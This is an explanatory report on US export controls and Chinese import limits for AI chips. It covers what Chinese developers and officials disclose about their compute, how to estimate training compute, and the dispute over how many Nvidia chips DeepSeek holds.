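# Undisclosed AI Chips and Computing Power in China: Export Controls, Secrecy and Confidence-Building

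## AI chips and the rules that govern their sale to China

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence. Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design most of the best ones, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted their export to China, arguing that large amounts of computing power could help China's armed forces and intelligence services. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have still kept training strong models. They seldom say how many advanced chips they hold, where the chips came from, or how much computing power ("compute") they used for a given model, and Chinese officials disclose little more. Observers variously attribute this silence to fear of US sanctions, ordinary commercial secrecy, or the secrecy of the Chinese state. The reason matters for trade policy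 and for whether rival governments could one day exchange information about compute to reduce the risk of miscalculation, as nuclear powers have exchanged data about missiles.

### What the chips do and how to count compute

Running a language model consists mostly of multiplying its parameters, a very large set of numbers, by other numbers and adding up the results. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip Nvidia sells, does many thousands at once. The relevant Nvidia generations are Hopper, which includes the H100, H800, H20 and H200, and its successor Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300. Huawei's Ascend series is the main Chinese alternative.

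Training a model takes vastly more arithmetic than answering one question with it. Developers feed the model text in short fragments called tokens, and the model predicts each next token. Every prediction costs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards costs about four more. Hence the standard estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

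Many recent models use only part of the network to process each token, and "active" refers to that part.

Training a model with 40 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, according to the formula. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and 40 per cent of the maximum is a reasonable guess at what a developer gets. At that rate one chip does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the run needs 2.5 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). That would take a single chip 285 years. It would take 2,000 chips 52 days and 10,000 chips ten or eleven days, if nothing slowed them down. The chips must also constantly exchange intermediate results, so the speed of the links between them matters nearly as much as the speed of each chip.

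This kind of estimate covers pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from a large body of text. It leaves out post-training (the later stages that refine the model), preliminary experiments and failed runs. A developer's whole research programme can easily use several times as much compute as the final run.

Companies own mixtures of chips, so analysts convert their holdings into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power. A B200 counts for about 2.3 and an H20 for about 0.15. A company with 10,000 of each would hold 20,000 chips but about 24,500 H100-equivalents, while one with 20,000 H20s would hold only 3,000. The conversion is usually based only on arithmetic speed. The H20 has more memory than the H100 and reads it faster, which helps considerably when running a finished model for customers, so the 0.15 figure understates its value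 for that purpose. The H200 counts as one because it does arithmetic no faster than the H100, though its larger memory makes it the better chip.

### Five facts a developer could disclose

"How much compute does this company have?" sounds like one question. A developer that wanted to answer it properly would have to publish five different facts:

- its total stock, meaning the number of chips it owns or rents on a given date
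- the types of chip in that stock
- the source of the chips: who sold them or rents them out, and when the deal took place
- their location, whether in mainland China, in Hong Kong or in a third country such as Malaysia
- the compute that went into one particular model, in GPU-hours or operations

Public disputes often treat these as the same thing. The 2.5 million GPU-hours in the example above are compatible with a company that owns 2,000 chips and with one that owns 50,000, so a modest figure for one training run and a large estimate of total stock can both be true. A developer can truthfully name the chip it used for one model without disclosing what other chips are in its data centres. A company that rents chips may own almost none and still train large models, and a careless count will include the rented chips twice, once for the owner and once for the renter.

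Unlike the other two facts, chip type, source and location, together with a date, are usually enough to determine whether a company obtained its chips lawfully. The US rules have changed often enough that the date can matter as much as the chip.

### The US rules since October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the first broad restrictions on 7 October 2022. They required a licence to send China any chip that exceeded both a limit on arithmetic performance and a limit on the speed of its links to other chips. The H100 and its predecessor, the A100, exceeded both. Nvidia then designed versions for the Chinese market, the H800 and A800, with the same arithmetic speed but slower links. Chinese companies could buy these without a licence for about a year. Because the rule depended mainly on where the goods were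 going, a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad could also buy chips that its parent could not, and renting chips in a foreign data centre needed no licence.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of link speed and relied on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's maximum speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The new limit was 4,800. An H100 and an H800 both score about 15,800, so the rule ended legal sales of the H800 to China. An H800 in a Chinese data centre may therefore have been bought legally in early 2023 or in breach of the rules in 2024, and examining the chip would not reveal which. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists other measures in the same package: controls on more kinds of chip-making equipment,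 which limit what Huawei and others can make for themselves, and changes to the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organisations to which US goods may not be sent without a licence.

BIS also closed a loophole for the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. From November 2023, a company headquartered in China needed a licence for controlled chips wherever it meant to install them. It later became unclear whether this requirement still applied. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, moved the requirement to a different part of the regulations, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that scheme. BIS did not confirm until 31 May 2026 that the requirement had stayed in force throughout, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*.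 The guidance let data centres that might have received chips without a proper licence keep using them until further notice, so BIS evidently thought that some data centres had received chips this way.

Chinese companies could still rent time on chips that non-Chinese firms owned in countries such as Malaysia or Japan. BIS warned in May 2025 that a supplier might need a licence if it knew the customer was training models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but ordinary commercial renting was still allowed.

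Nvidia had meanwhile produced the H20 for direct sale to China. Its TPP of about 2,400 was below the 2023 limits, so Nvidia could sell it without a licence until April 2025, when the US government told the company that the H20 would need one too, and sales stopped. In July 2025 Nvidia said that the government had promised to grant the licences, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China in return.

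After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping later that year, Trump said that he would allow sales of the much stronger H200. The rule that followed took effect on 15 January 2026. BIS had reviewed applications for chips of the H200's class with a presumption of denial, and the rule replaced this with case-by-case review. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists conditions that include proof of sufficient supply for US customers, third-party testing in the United States, and checks on who the customers are and who can access the chips remotely. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* adds that applicants must describe the physical security of the chips' final site and certify that nobody will pass models trained on the chips to users unknown to BIS. Because of the testing requirement,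 chips from Taiwan go to China through the United States, where they incur a 25 per cent tariff.

| Chip | H100-equivalents | Direct sale to China under US rules |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | Licence necessary since 2022 |
| H800 | 1 | Free until October 2023, licence necessary since |
| H20 | about 0.15 | Free until April 2025, licence necessary since |
| H200 | 1 | Licence always necessary; case-by-case review since January 2026 |
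| B200 | about 2.3 | Licence always necessary; presumption of denial |

Through licensing, BIS learns the buyer's name, the quantity and type of chip, and the destination, which is most of what Chinese companies decline to publish. Some of this became public in November 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reported applications to sell China 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips, of which BIS had approved more than 879,000. BIS gave those approvals within six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, both of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The committee also alleged that Nvidia had proposed to rely on possible smuggling fronts for some sales. This allegation comes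 from a congressional critic of the sales and deserves less trust than the totals, which come from the licensing files. The totals count chips approved for sale, which may not all have been shipped.

Actual shipments were far smaller. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November 2026 that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October but was no longer shipping them, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Kress gave no reason for the halt. Sales of the H200, a Hopper chip, remain lawful with a licence.

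Blackwell chips have stayed under the stricter policy, and Congress may soon write that policy into law. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that three measures on exports to China were moving into the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to include them. One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. As of 5 December, the defence bill has not passed.

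### The rule on renting computing power abroad

The largest remaining gap narrowed on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is. The rule also applies to Macau and to all countries under a US arms embargo. BIS will review applications case by case. The text uses the term "super intelligence" or "SI" chips because an executive order replaced "AI" with that term.

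Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined TPP of 12 million, at one data centre or across several that work as a unified whole. That is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s by TPP, so a Chinese developer may still rent a few hundred chips without anyone needing a licence. The training run in the example above would take about four and a half months on 760 H100s, which is slow but feasible. Renting small blocks of chips at many unconnected sites would also stay under the threshold. Those chips would be of little use for a single large training run because they could not work as one cluster, but they would be adequate for experiments or for answering customers' questions.

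The owner or operator of a data centre needs a licence when it begins to serve a Chinese company above the threshold, even if it bought the chips for other customers. Rentals above the threshold that began before the rule's effective date of 19 November 2026 can continue for now, but the data centres have 90 days from that date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks posts for a social-media feed or products for a shopper. On this reading, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, could rent thousands of chips for its video feeds but would fall under the rule if it trained a language model on them. It is not obvious how a data centre could distinguish the two uses from outside.

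Exporters now also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion (the rerouting of controlled chips from a declared buyer to one not allowed to receive them). Companies headquartered in the United States can still ship to their own sites in these countries if the exporter reports the shipment. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

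On the common reading, Chinese companies could lawfully rent computing power abroad on a large scale before the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its 2026 rule on remote access, except in military cases. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as a way to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions. The rule's text refers to "new restrictions", which would be odd if the old ones had already applied. But the text also includes claims about the legal status of earlier data centres with Chinese customers, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". A Chinese company that rented abroad in 2025 had good reason to think it was acting lawfully, but it now has somewhat less reason to be sure.

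The new rule also makes the location where a model was trained more sensitive. Until November 2026, a developer that said it had trained a model in a foreign data centre was usually describing a legal workaround. BIS can now use the same statement to look for a missing licence. Data centre operators must also investigate who owns and controls their customers, so they and US officials will receive more of this information whether or not developers publish it.

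### China's own limits on foreign chips

Chinese companies need permission from Beijing as well as Washington to buy American AI chips. Beijing wants them to buy Chinese chips, and it began to obstruct purchases from Nvidia soon after the United States allowed them again. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from ordering it. In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that new data centres with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips already installed. The ban did not cover privately funded data centres. Beijing had not publicly announced any such order, and it is unclear how strictly the ban applies in December 2026.

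The United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but Beijing did not consent to imports until the summer. Each company could buy up to 100,000 chips, according to a Financial Times report cited in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). That makes a maximum of about one million, in the same range as the 879,000 approvals in the House committee's files, which gives the newspaper's figure some support. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, cites analysts who saw Beijing's change of course in July as a way to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while self-sufficiency remained the goal. Officials reportedly told companies that they could have limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, and should favour Chinese processors for running finished models.

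By August ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 H200s each. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's US allowance has to stay outside the mainland. Much of it has ended up in Hong Kong. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips need a US licence to go there. But Hong Kong is outside the mainland's customs border, so they can arrive without Beijing's import approval. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, Reuters report in AsiaOne, 2026).

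The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed $30,000 each, that many chips would have cost about $18 billion, while the $2.4 billion of Hopper sales in the latest quarter would pay for about 80,000 H200s. Sales in earlier quarters may explain part of the difference. The figure also comes from only two anonymous people, so it is safer to treat it as a sign that the stockpile is large than as a count.

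Prices in mainland China suggest that the limits are restricting supply. One of Reuters' sources said that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan by the end of October, about three times its price a year earlier. A server with Blackwell chips, which almost no Chinese company can legally import, cost more than 20 million yuan. Intermediaries have moved small, unspecified numbers of H200s from Hong Kong to the mainland. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that US rules allow, at a combined list price above $35 billion.

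As of December 2026, small numbers of H200s have entered the mainland with Beijing's approval, but Beijing has yet to approve large imports. Almost everything known about these limits comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. Reuters got no reply from the National Development and Reform Commission (China's main planning agency), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology or the Hong Kong government for its November report, which AsiaOne carried. The US publishes its rules in the Federal Register, whereas a Chinese company may learn its import quota only by talking to an official.

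A chip can satisfy one government's rules and break the other's. An H200 that the US licensed for sale to Tencent breaks Chinese rules if a broker brings it in from Hong Kong without approval. A Blackwell server in a private data centre near Shanghai probably got there in breach of US law. An H20 bought legally in 2024 may no longer be allowed in a data centre that has since taken state money. A developer that published a full list of its chips would therefore reveal any violations to both governments.

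## What Chinese developers and officials publish about compute, and what they leave out

Many of China's strongest models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download the learned numbers (weights) that make up the model. Developers usually also publish a technical report that explains the model's design and training at length. They publish much less about the chips used, as do developers in other countries.

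### An audit of 4,000 models

The broadest count so far is by Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*. They work at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, and at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. They took the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in early May 2026 and looked for any sign of the chips used to train them. They checked each model's Hugging Face description page, its GitHub code repository and its research paper, if it had one. They could find no sign for more than 40 per cent of the models. They found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 of 3,876 models, or 41 per cent.

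The researchers used software to search each document for terms specific to a particular chip maker. "CUDA", the software programmers use to run code on Nvidia chips, counts as strong evidence for Nvidia, and "CANN", Huawei's counterpart, counts as strong evidence for Huawei. A strong term can be enough to identify the chip maker. If the software finds only weak hints, it passes the text to a language model, which must give a definite answer.

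This method can count developers as having disclosed their training chips when they haven't. If a company trained a model on Huawei chips and then published CUDA code so that customers could run it on Nvidia chips, the software could record the model as Nvidia-trained. Some of the other terms on the list, such as Apple's CoreML, refer to tools for running finished models and are not evidence of how a model was trained. The share of models whose developers actually state the training chip is therefore probably below 60 per cent.

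The method can also miss real disclosures. The software does not track Cerebras or SambaNova, two American chip makers, and its list of seven Chinese makers omits T-Head, Alibaba's chip subsidiary. A developer that openly named T-Head chips could be recorded as not disclosing its chips. Ríos and colleagues note that some information appears only in Chinese-language announcements, which they did not check.

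The audit also counts a model as disclosed if its developer merely names a chip maker, even when nobody knows how many chips the developer used, for how long, or where they came from. It gives no separate figure for Chinese models, so it can't be used to tell whether Chinese developers are more secretive than others.

Developers of closed models, whose weights stay private, seem to disclose even less. Ríos and colleagues cite the research group Epoch AI's database of notable models, which lists training hardware for only 38 per cent of the closed ones. They expect the share of developers who report it directly to be even lower. Anthropic and OpenAI have both been publicly linked to chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, but neither states which chips trained which model. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's newsletter, counts mentions of chips in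 research papers. It notes that the largest developers publish less of their best work and that many papers based on cloud services name no chip.

The audit's most specific finding on China is that Zhipu AI, a Beijing company, was the only notable developer whose training documentation named Huawei's Ascend chips. The audit's summary makes the stronger claim that Chinese developers "increasingly mix in domestic accelerators", but the evidence it cites for DeepSeek and Alibaba comes from press reports. DeepSeek may well have trained on Huawei chips, but it does not state this in its model cards or technical reports.

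Apart from trade policy, users have a practical reason to want this information. Different chips add up long lists of numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding, and the small errors can build up until the model gives different answers. Research cited in the audit found that accuracy varied by up to 9 per cent, partly because of the chips the model ran on. Such differences are easier to trace when a developer names its training chip.

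### What the developers' own reports state

DeepSeek used to disclose more about its training compute than it does now. Its report on V3, a model released in December 2024, said that training took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours (quoted in *DeepResearchEval*, 2026). The report on the successor, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), is very detailed about nearly everything else, including the number of layers, the learning rate at each stage and the number of tokens the model processes before each update. DeepSeek also discloses that one of its computing clusters can run hundreds of thousands of sandboxes (isolated environments in which a model practises using software) at once. But the chapters on infrastructure, pre-training and post-training do not name the chip used for the training run, or give the number of chips or the GPU-hours.

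According to the V4 report, DeepSeek used both Nvidia and Huawei chips to test a method of hiding the delays that occur when chips exchange data. It published the CUDA version of the code. The report also refers to "our GPU cluster", while it calls Huawei's chips NPUs, and describes a routine for generating text that uses a kind of shared memory Nvidia introduced with its Hopper chips. So DeepSeek almost certainly has Hopper chips or newer ones. These details do not establish which chips it used for pre-training, and they are consistent with H800s bought lawfully in 2023 as well as H100s or Blackwell chips obtained in breach of US rules.

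The compute for V4 is easier to work out because DeepSeek publishes both numbers that the standard formula needs. V4-Pro, the larger version, has 49 billion active parameters and learned from 33 trillion tokens:

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

If H100s did this work at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, it would take about 6.7 million GPU-hours, or four weeks on 10,000 chips. The real figure could be considerably lower, since DeepSeek does part of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which Hopper chips process about twice as fast. V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion training tokens, needed about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Outsiders can therefore use the report to estimate the compute for one model quite well, but not to estimate how many chips DeepSeek has in total or to work out where they are and who sold them.

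Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, gave similar information. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion tokens of training data, and *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025), a set of reading notes on the report, says that Moonshot used H800s. With K2's 32 billion active parameters, pre-training comes to about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations.

The compute used to train K2's successor, K3, is harder to estimate. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) gives 104 billion active parameters, but the formula also needs the number of training tokens, and NVIDIA's web page *Kimi K3* lists the size of the text training data as "Undisclosed". If K3 was trained on as much text as K2, pre-training took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about the same as for V4-Pro. If it was trained on as much text as V4-Pro, pre-training took 2.1 × 10²⁵. The paper's abstract also reports that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient to scale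 up as K2, but the compute used for either model can't be calculated from that ratio alone.

| Developer and model | Type of chip | Compute for the model | Total stock, source and location of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, V4-Pro | Not stated | Not stated; about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations from parameters and tokens | Not stated |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2 | Nvidia H800 | About 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations from parameters and tokens | Not checked |
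| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | Not checked | Active parameters given; tokens "Undisclosed" on Nvidia's page | Not checked |
| Zhipu, at least one model | Huawei Ascend, according to the audit | Not checked | Not checked |
| Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Tencent | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

"Not checked" is no evidence that a developer is silent.

A technical report can easily include this information. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) states in two sentences that Arcee, a small American company, trained its largest model on 2,048 B300s and two smaller ones on clusters of 512 H200s, and that a company called Prime Intellect managed the clusters. Arcee, however, can lawfully use any Nvidia chip it can afford.

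Some researchers are just as open about Chinese chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of V4-Flash on 128 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips in eight servers. The run had 800 steps, each with 128 text samples of up to 8,192 tokens, for a total of at most 840 million tokens. It took about 6.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, and DeepSeek's pre-training of the same model took about 38,000 times as many. The paper is good evidence that Ascend chips can further train a large model without the run failing, and that a team in this field can name domestic chips in public. It is weak evidence about pre-training, which requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks.

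### China's official totals

Chinese officials publish figures for national computing capacity several times a year. They call capacity meant for AI "intelligent computing", as opposed to general-purpose computing, and measure it in EFLOPS (10¹⁸ operations a second). Some announcements use PFLOPS, a unit one-thousandth the size.

The latest official total for China's intelligent computing capacity is 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, 146 per cent more than a year earlier. Xie Cun, who heads the telecommunications bureau of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, announced the figure on 20 October, according to *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. The ministry wants capacity to reach 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). Meeting that target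 would take growth of about 37 per cent a year, far slower than the recent pace.

| Date | Intelligent computing, EFLOPS | Precision, where stated |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 | |
| June 2025 | 788 | |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | |
| March 2026 | 1,880 | FP16 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 (ministry) or 2,400 (data institute) | FP16 for the ministry's figure |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | |

FP16 means the figure counts operations on 16-bit numbers. Chips are much faster at low precision. An H100's AI circuits can do about 15 times as many operations a second on 16-bit numbers as its ordinary circuits can on 32-bit numbers. A total without a stated precision could therefore be off by more than a factor of ten.

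A switch from 32-bit to 16-bit counting probably explains a jump in China's official computing figures in early 2025. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) gives the ministry's count for the end of 2024 as 280 EFLOPS in total, including 90 EFLOPS of intelligent computing. *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025) reports that six months later the ministry put intelligent computing alone at 788 EFLOPS. An earlier government plan, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, set a 2025 target of just over 300 EFLOPS in total, with 35 per cent of it intelligent, or about 105 EFLOPS. It is hard to believe that China installed nearly 700 EFLOPS of intelligent computing in half a year and reached more than seven times its target. However, neither the Academy nor Gu mentions a change in counting.

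Since then the ministry's figures have been consistent. A Xinhua item on the National Bureau of Statistics website gives 2,185 EFLOPS at FP16 for June 2026, up 177 per cent in a year. That implies 789 EFLOPS in June 2025, almost exactly what the ministry published at the time, so the ministry was very likely counting at FP16 by mid-2025. The September total fits the same trend, so it is probably in FP16 too, though Xie did not specify this in the remarks Xinhua reported.

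A second official series, from the National Data Administration, does not quite match the ministry's. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports the data administration's figure of 1.59 million PFLOPS for the end of 2025. In August 2026 the director of the National Institute of Data Development gave 2.4 million PFLOPS for the end of June, a rise of 50.9 per cent since December, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026), a minor news outlet. That rise is consistent with the data administration's December total. But 2.4 million PFLOPS (2,400 EFLOPS) is about 215 EFLOPS more than the ministry counted for the same date. The gap is equivalent to about 215,000 H100s, more than ten times the number of H200s that ByteDance and Tencent had received by August. The ministry and the data administration may define intelligent computing differently, or one may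 count facilities that the other misses.

### Why a national total reveals so little about chips

At FP16 an H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 2,592 EFLOPS is equivalent to about 2.6 million H100s. The same total could come from 17 million H20s or around 3.3 million Ascend 910Cs. The real stock must be some mixture, and the total is compatible with China relying mostly on Nvidia or having largely switched to Huawei. The total also doesn't distinguish lawfully bought H800s from smuggled H100s, because both do arithmetic at the same speed.

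Xinhua's report also does not indicate whether the ministry's count includes Hong Kong. The 600,000 H200s that Reuters' sources said were there would amount to about 600 EFLOPS, nearly a quarter of the September total. The report does not explain how the ministry gathers its data, or whether the owner of a private data centre with illegally exported Blackwell servers would have to report them. The count presumably excludes what Chinese companies rent in Malaysia or Japan, although rented computing power can be very important to a developer such as ByteDance.

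National capacity is also a poor guide to what any one developer can do. If every chip in the September total worked on a single job at 40 per cent of its maximum speed, the country could repeat the pre-training of V4-Pro in less than three hours. Nobody can do this, because the chips belong to many owners in many places and most are used for other work. A developer's prospects depend on how many good chips it can connect at one site. The Digital China Summit (2026) website comes closest to giving that number, reporting that China has 52 facilities with more than 10,000 accelerator cards each. Together they hold at least 520,000 cards, but "accelerator card" covers weak chips as well as strong ones. That many cards would provide 520 EFLOPS if they were all H100s, but less than 80 if they were all H20s.

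The same page reports that 71.4 per cent of server racks nationwide are in use. A rack may be in use while its chips are idle for much of the day, and the figure does not show how much of the use is for training, answering customers' questions or military work.

Officials seem to have finer data than they publish. By the end of March 2026 a national platform for monitoring and allocating computing power had connected 1.37 million PFLOPS, according to CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel. That was 73 per cent of the total, more than 80 per cent of which was in eight designated regional hubs. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that in September the ministry announced it had achieved coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide. To monitor a data centre and send work to it, the platform's operators need to know at least where it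 is and how much free capacity it has. They would probably also need to know the type of chip, since software for Nvidia chips does not run unchanged on Huawei's, but they would not need to know who sold the chips or when.

The United States publishes no national total of computing power. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) attributes this to private companies owning most American AI infrastructure and measuring it by different standards. China is therefore more open about its national capacity, though its figures are hard to interpret. Its officials disclose much less about individual data centres and companies.

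Public tenders provide a little of this detail. When a Chinese university or state body buys servers by open bidding, the notice may specify the chip model, quantity and price. Private companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot can buy chips without issuing a tender, so these notices cover few of the chips used for the best-known models.

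## The dispute over DeepSeek's hardware

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI for trading and ran its AI chips in its own data centres. According to *DeepSeek Debates*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), High-Flyer invested in 10,000 Nvidia A100s in 2021, before any US export controls on AI chips, and spun off DeepSeek in May 2023.

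DeepSeek described this cluster in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a paper co-written by its founder, Liang Wenfeng. According to the paper, the company built the cluster in 2021 with 10,000 A100s in about 1,250 servers. It used a version of the A100 that plugs into ordinary servers and is about 83 per cent as fast as the version in Nvidia's own server. The whole cluster cost about half as much as one made of Nvidia's servers. DeepSeek's engineers therefore had experience getting high performance from cheaper hardware well before anyone disputed their figures.

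The paper came out in August 2024, almost two years after the United States restricted the A100. It gives the type and number of chips and the year, which is enough to tell that the purchase was lawful. In arithmetic speed, 10,000 A100s equal roughly 3,000 H100s. An and colleagues also wrote that AI developers need at least tens of thousands of GPUs because researchers often train several models at once.

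### What the V3 figures count

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) it wrote that pre-training took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. The model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek then spent some more time on teaching the model to handle longer texts and on post-training:

- pre-training: 14.8 × 180,000 ≈ 2,664,000 GPU-hours
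- longer texts: 119,000 GPU-hours
- post-training: 5,000 GPU-hours
- total: 2,788,000 GPU-hours

Dividing the total GPU-hours by 2,048 chips gives 1,361 hours per chip, or about 57 days. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which brings the cost to $5.576 million.

The standard formula for training compute offers a check on this. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was reportedly trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To do that in 2.664 million GPU-hours, each chip had to average about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly a third of an H800's maximum with 16-bit numbers. Good engineers can achieve that rate, and DeepSeek also did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, which is faster. V3's training can therefore be explained without assuming thousands of hidden chips. The check can't prove the figure,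 though, because outsiders can count a published model's parameters but can't verify the number of training tokens.

The $5.6 million covers much less than many readers assumed. DeepSeek stated in the report that the figure excluded earlier research and ablation experiments, in which developers change one part of a model to see what difference it makes. The figure also excluded the training of an internal R1-series model, whose reasoning DeepSeek used to refine V3. The price is also notional. At an assumed $30,000 each, buying 2,048 H800s would have cost about $60 million, not including servers and cables.

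DeepSeek's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (May 2025) repeats the number of chips, presenting "just 2,048 NVIDIA H800 GPUs" as evidence that clever design lets small teams compete with companies that have tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The V3 report refers to "our cluster with 2048 H800 GPUs" but does not state that DeepSeek had no others, although a reader could easily infer this. DeepSeek had described 10,000 A100s four months before that report.

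### The claim of 50,000 chips

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Technology shares fell sharply as investors wondered whether AI needed so many Nvidia chips. That month Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC, without giving a source, that he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s but could not talk about them because of US export controls.

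The number may have come from Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who had guessed in late 2024 that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Hopper chips. At the end of January, Patel and colleagues objected that some people had assumed these were all H100s. They estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s, and added that it had ordered many more H20s. DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared the chips, which were in more than one place, and used them for trading, serving customers, training and research.

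If the other 30,000 chips were H20s, the whole stock came to about 24,500 H100-equivalents, half of what Wang claimed. About 40,000 of the 50,000 chips would then be H800s and H20s, which had an obvious lawful route into China, whereas none of the chips in Wang's account had one.

Patel and colleagues say they "believe" these numbers and refer readers to a subscription product for the detailed analysis. SemiAnalysis follows the chip trade closely, so its estimate deserves more weight than a remark in a television interview, but the firm has not published its evidence.

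US officials made a vaguer accusation in June 2025, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s procured after the controls began, according to a later Reuters report carried by CTV News (*China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*). Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. It also confirmed that the H800s had arrived before they were restricted, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

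| Who made the claim | What it counts | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, August 2024 | One cluster, built in 2021 | 10,000 A100s | About 3,000 |
| DeepSeek, December 2024 | One training run | 2,048 H800s | 2,048 |
| Alexandr Wang, January 2025 | Total stock | 50,000 H100s | 50,000 |
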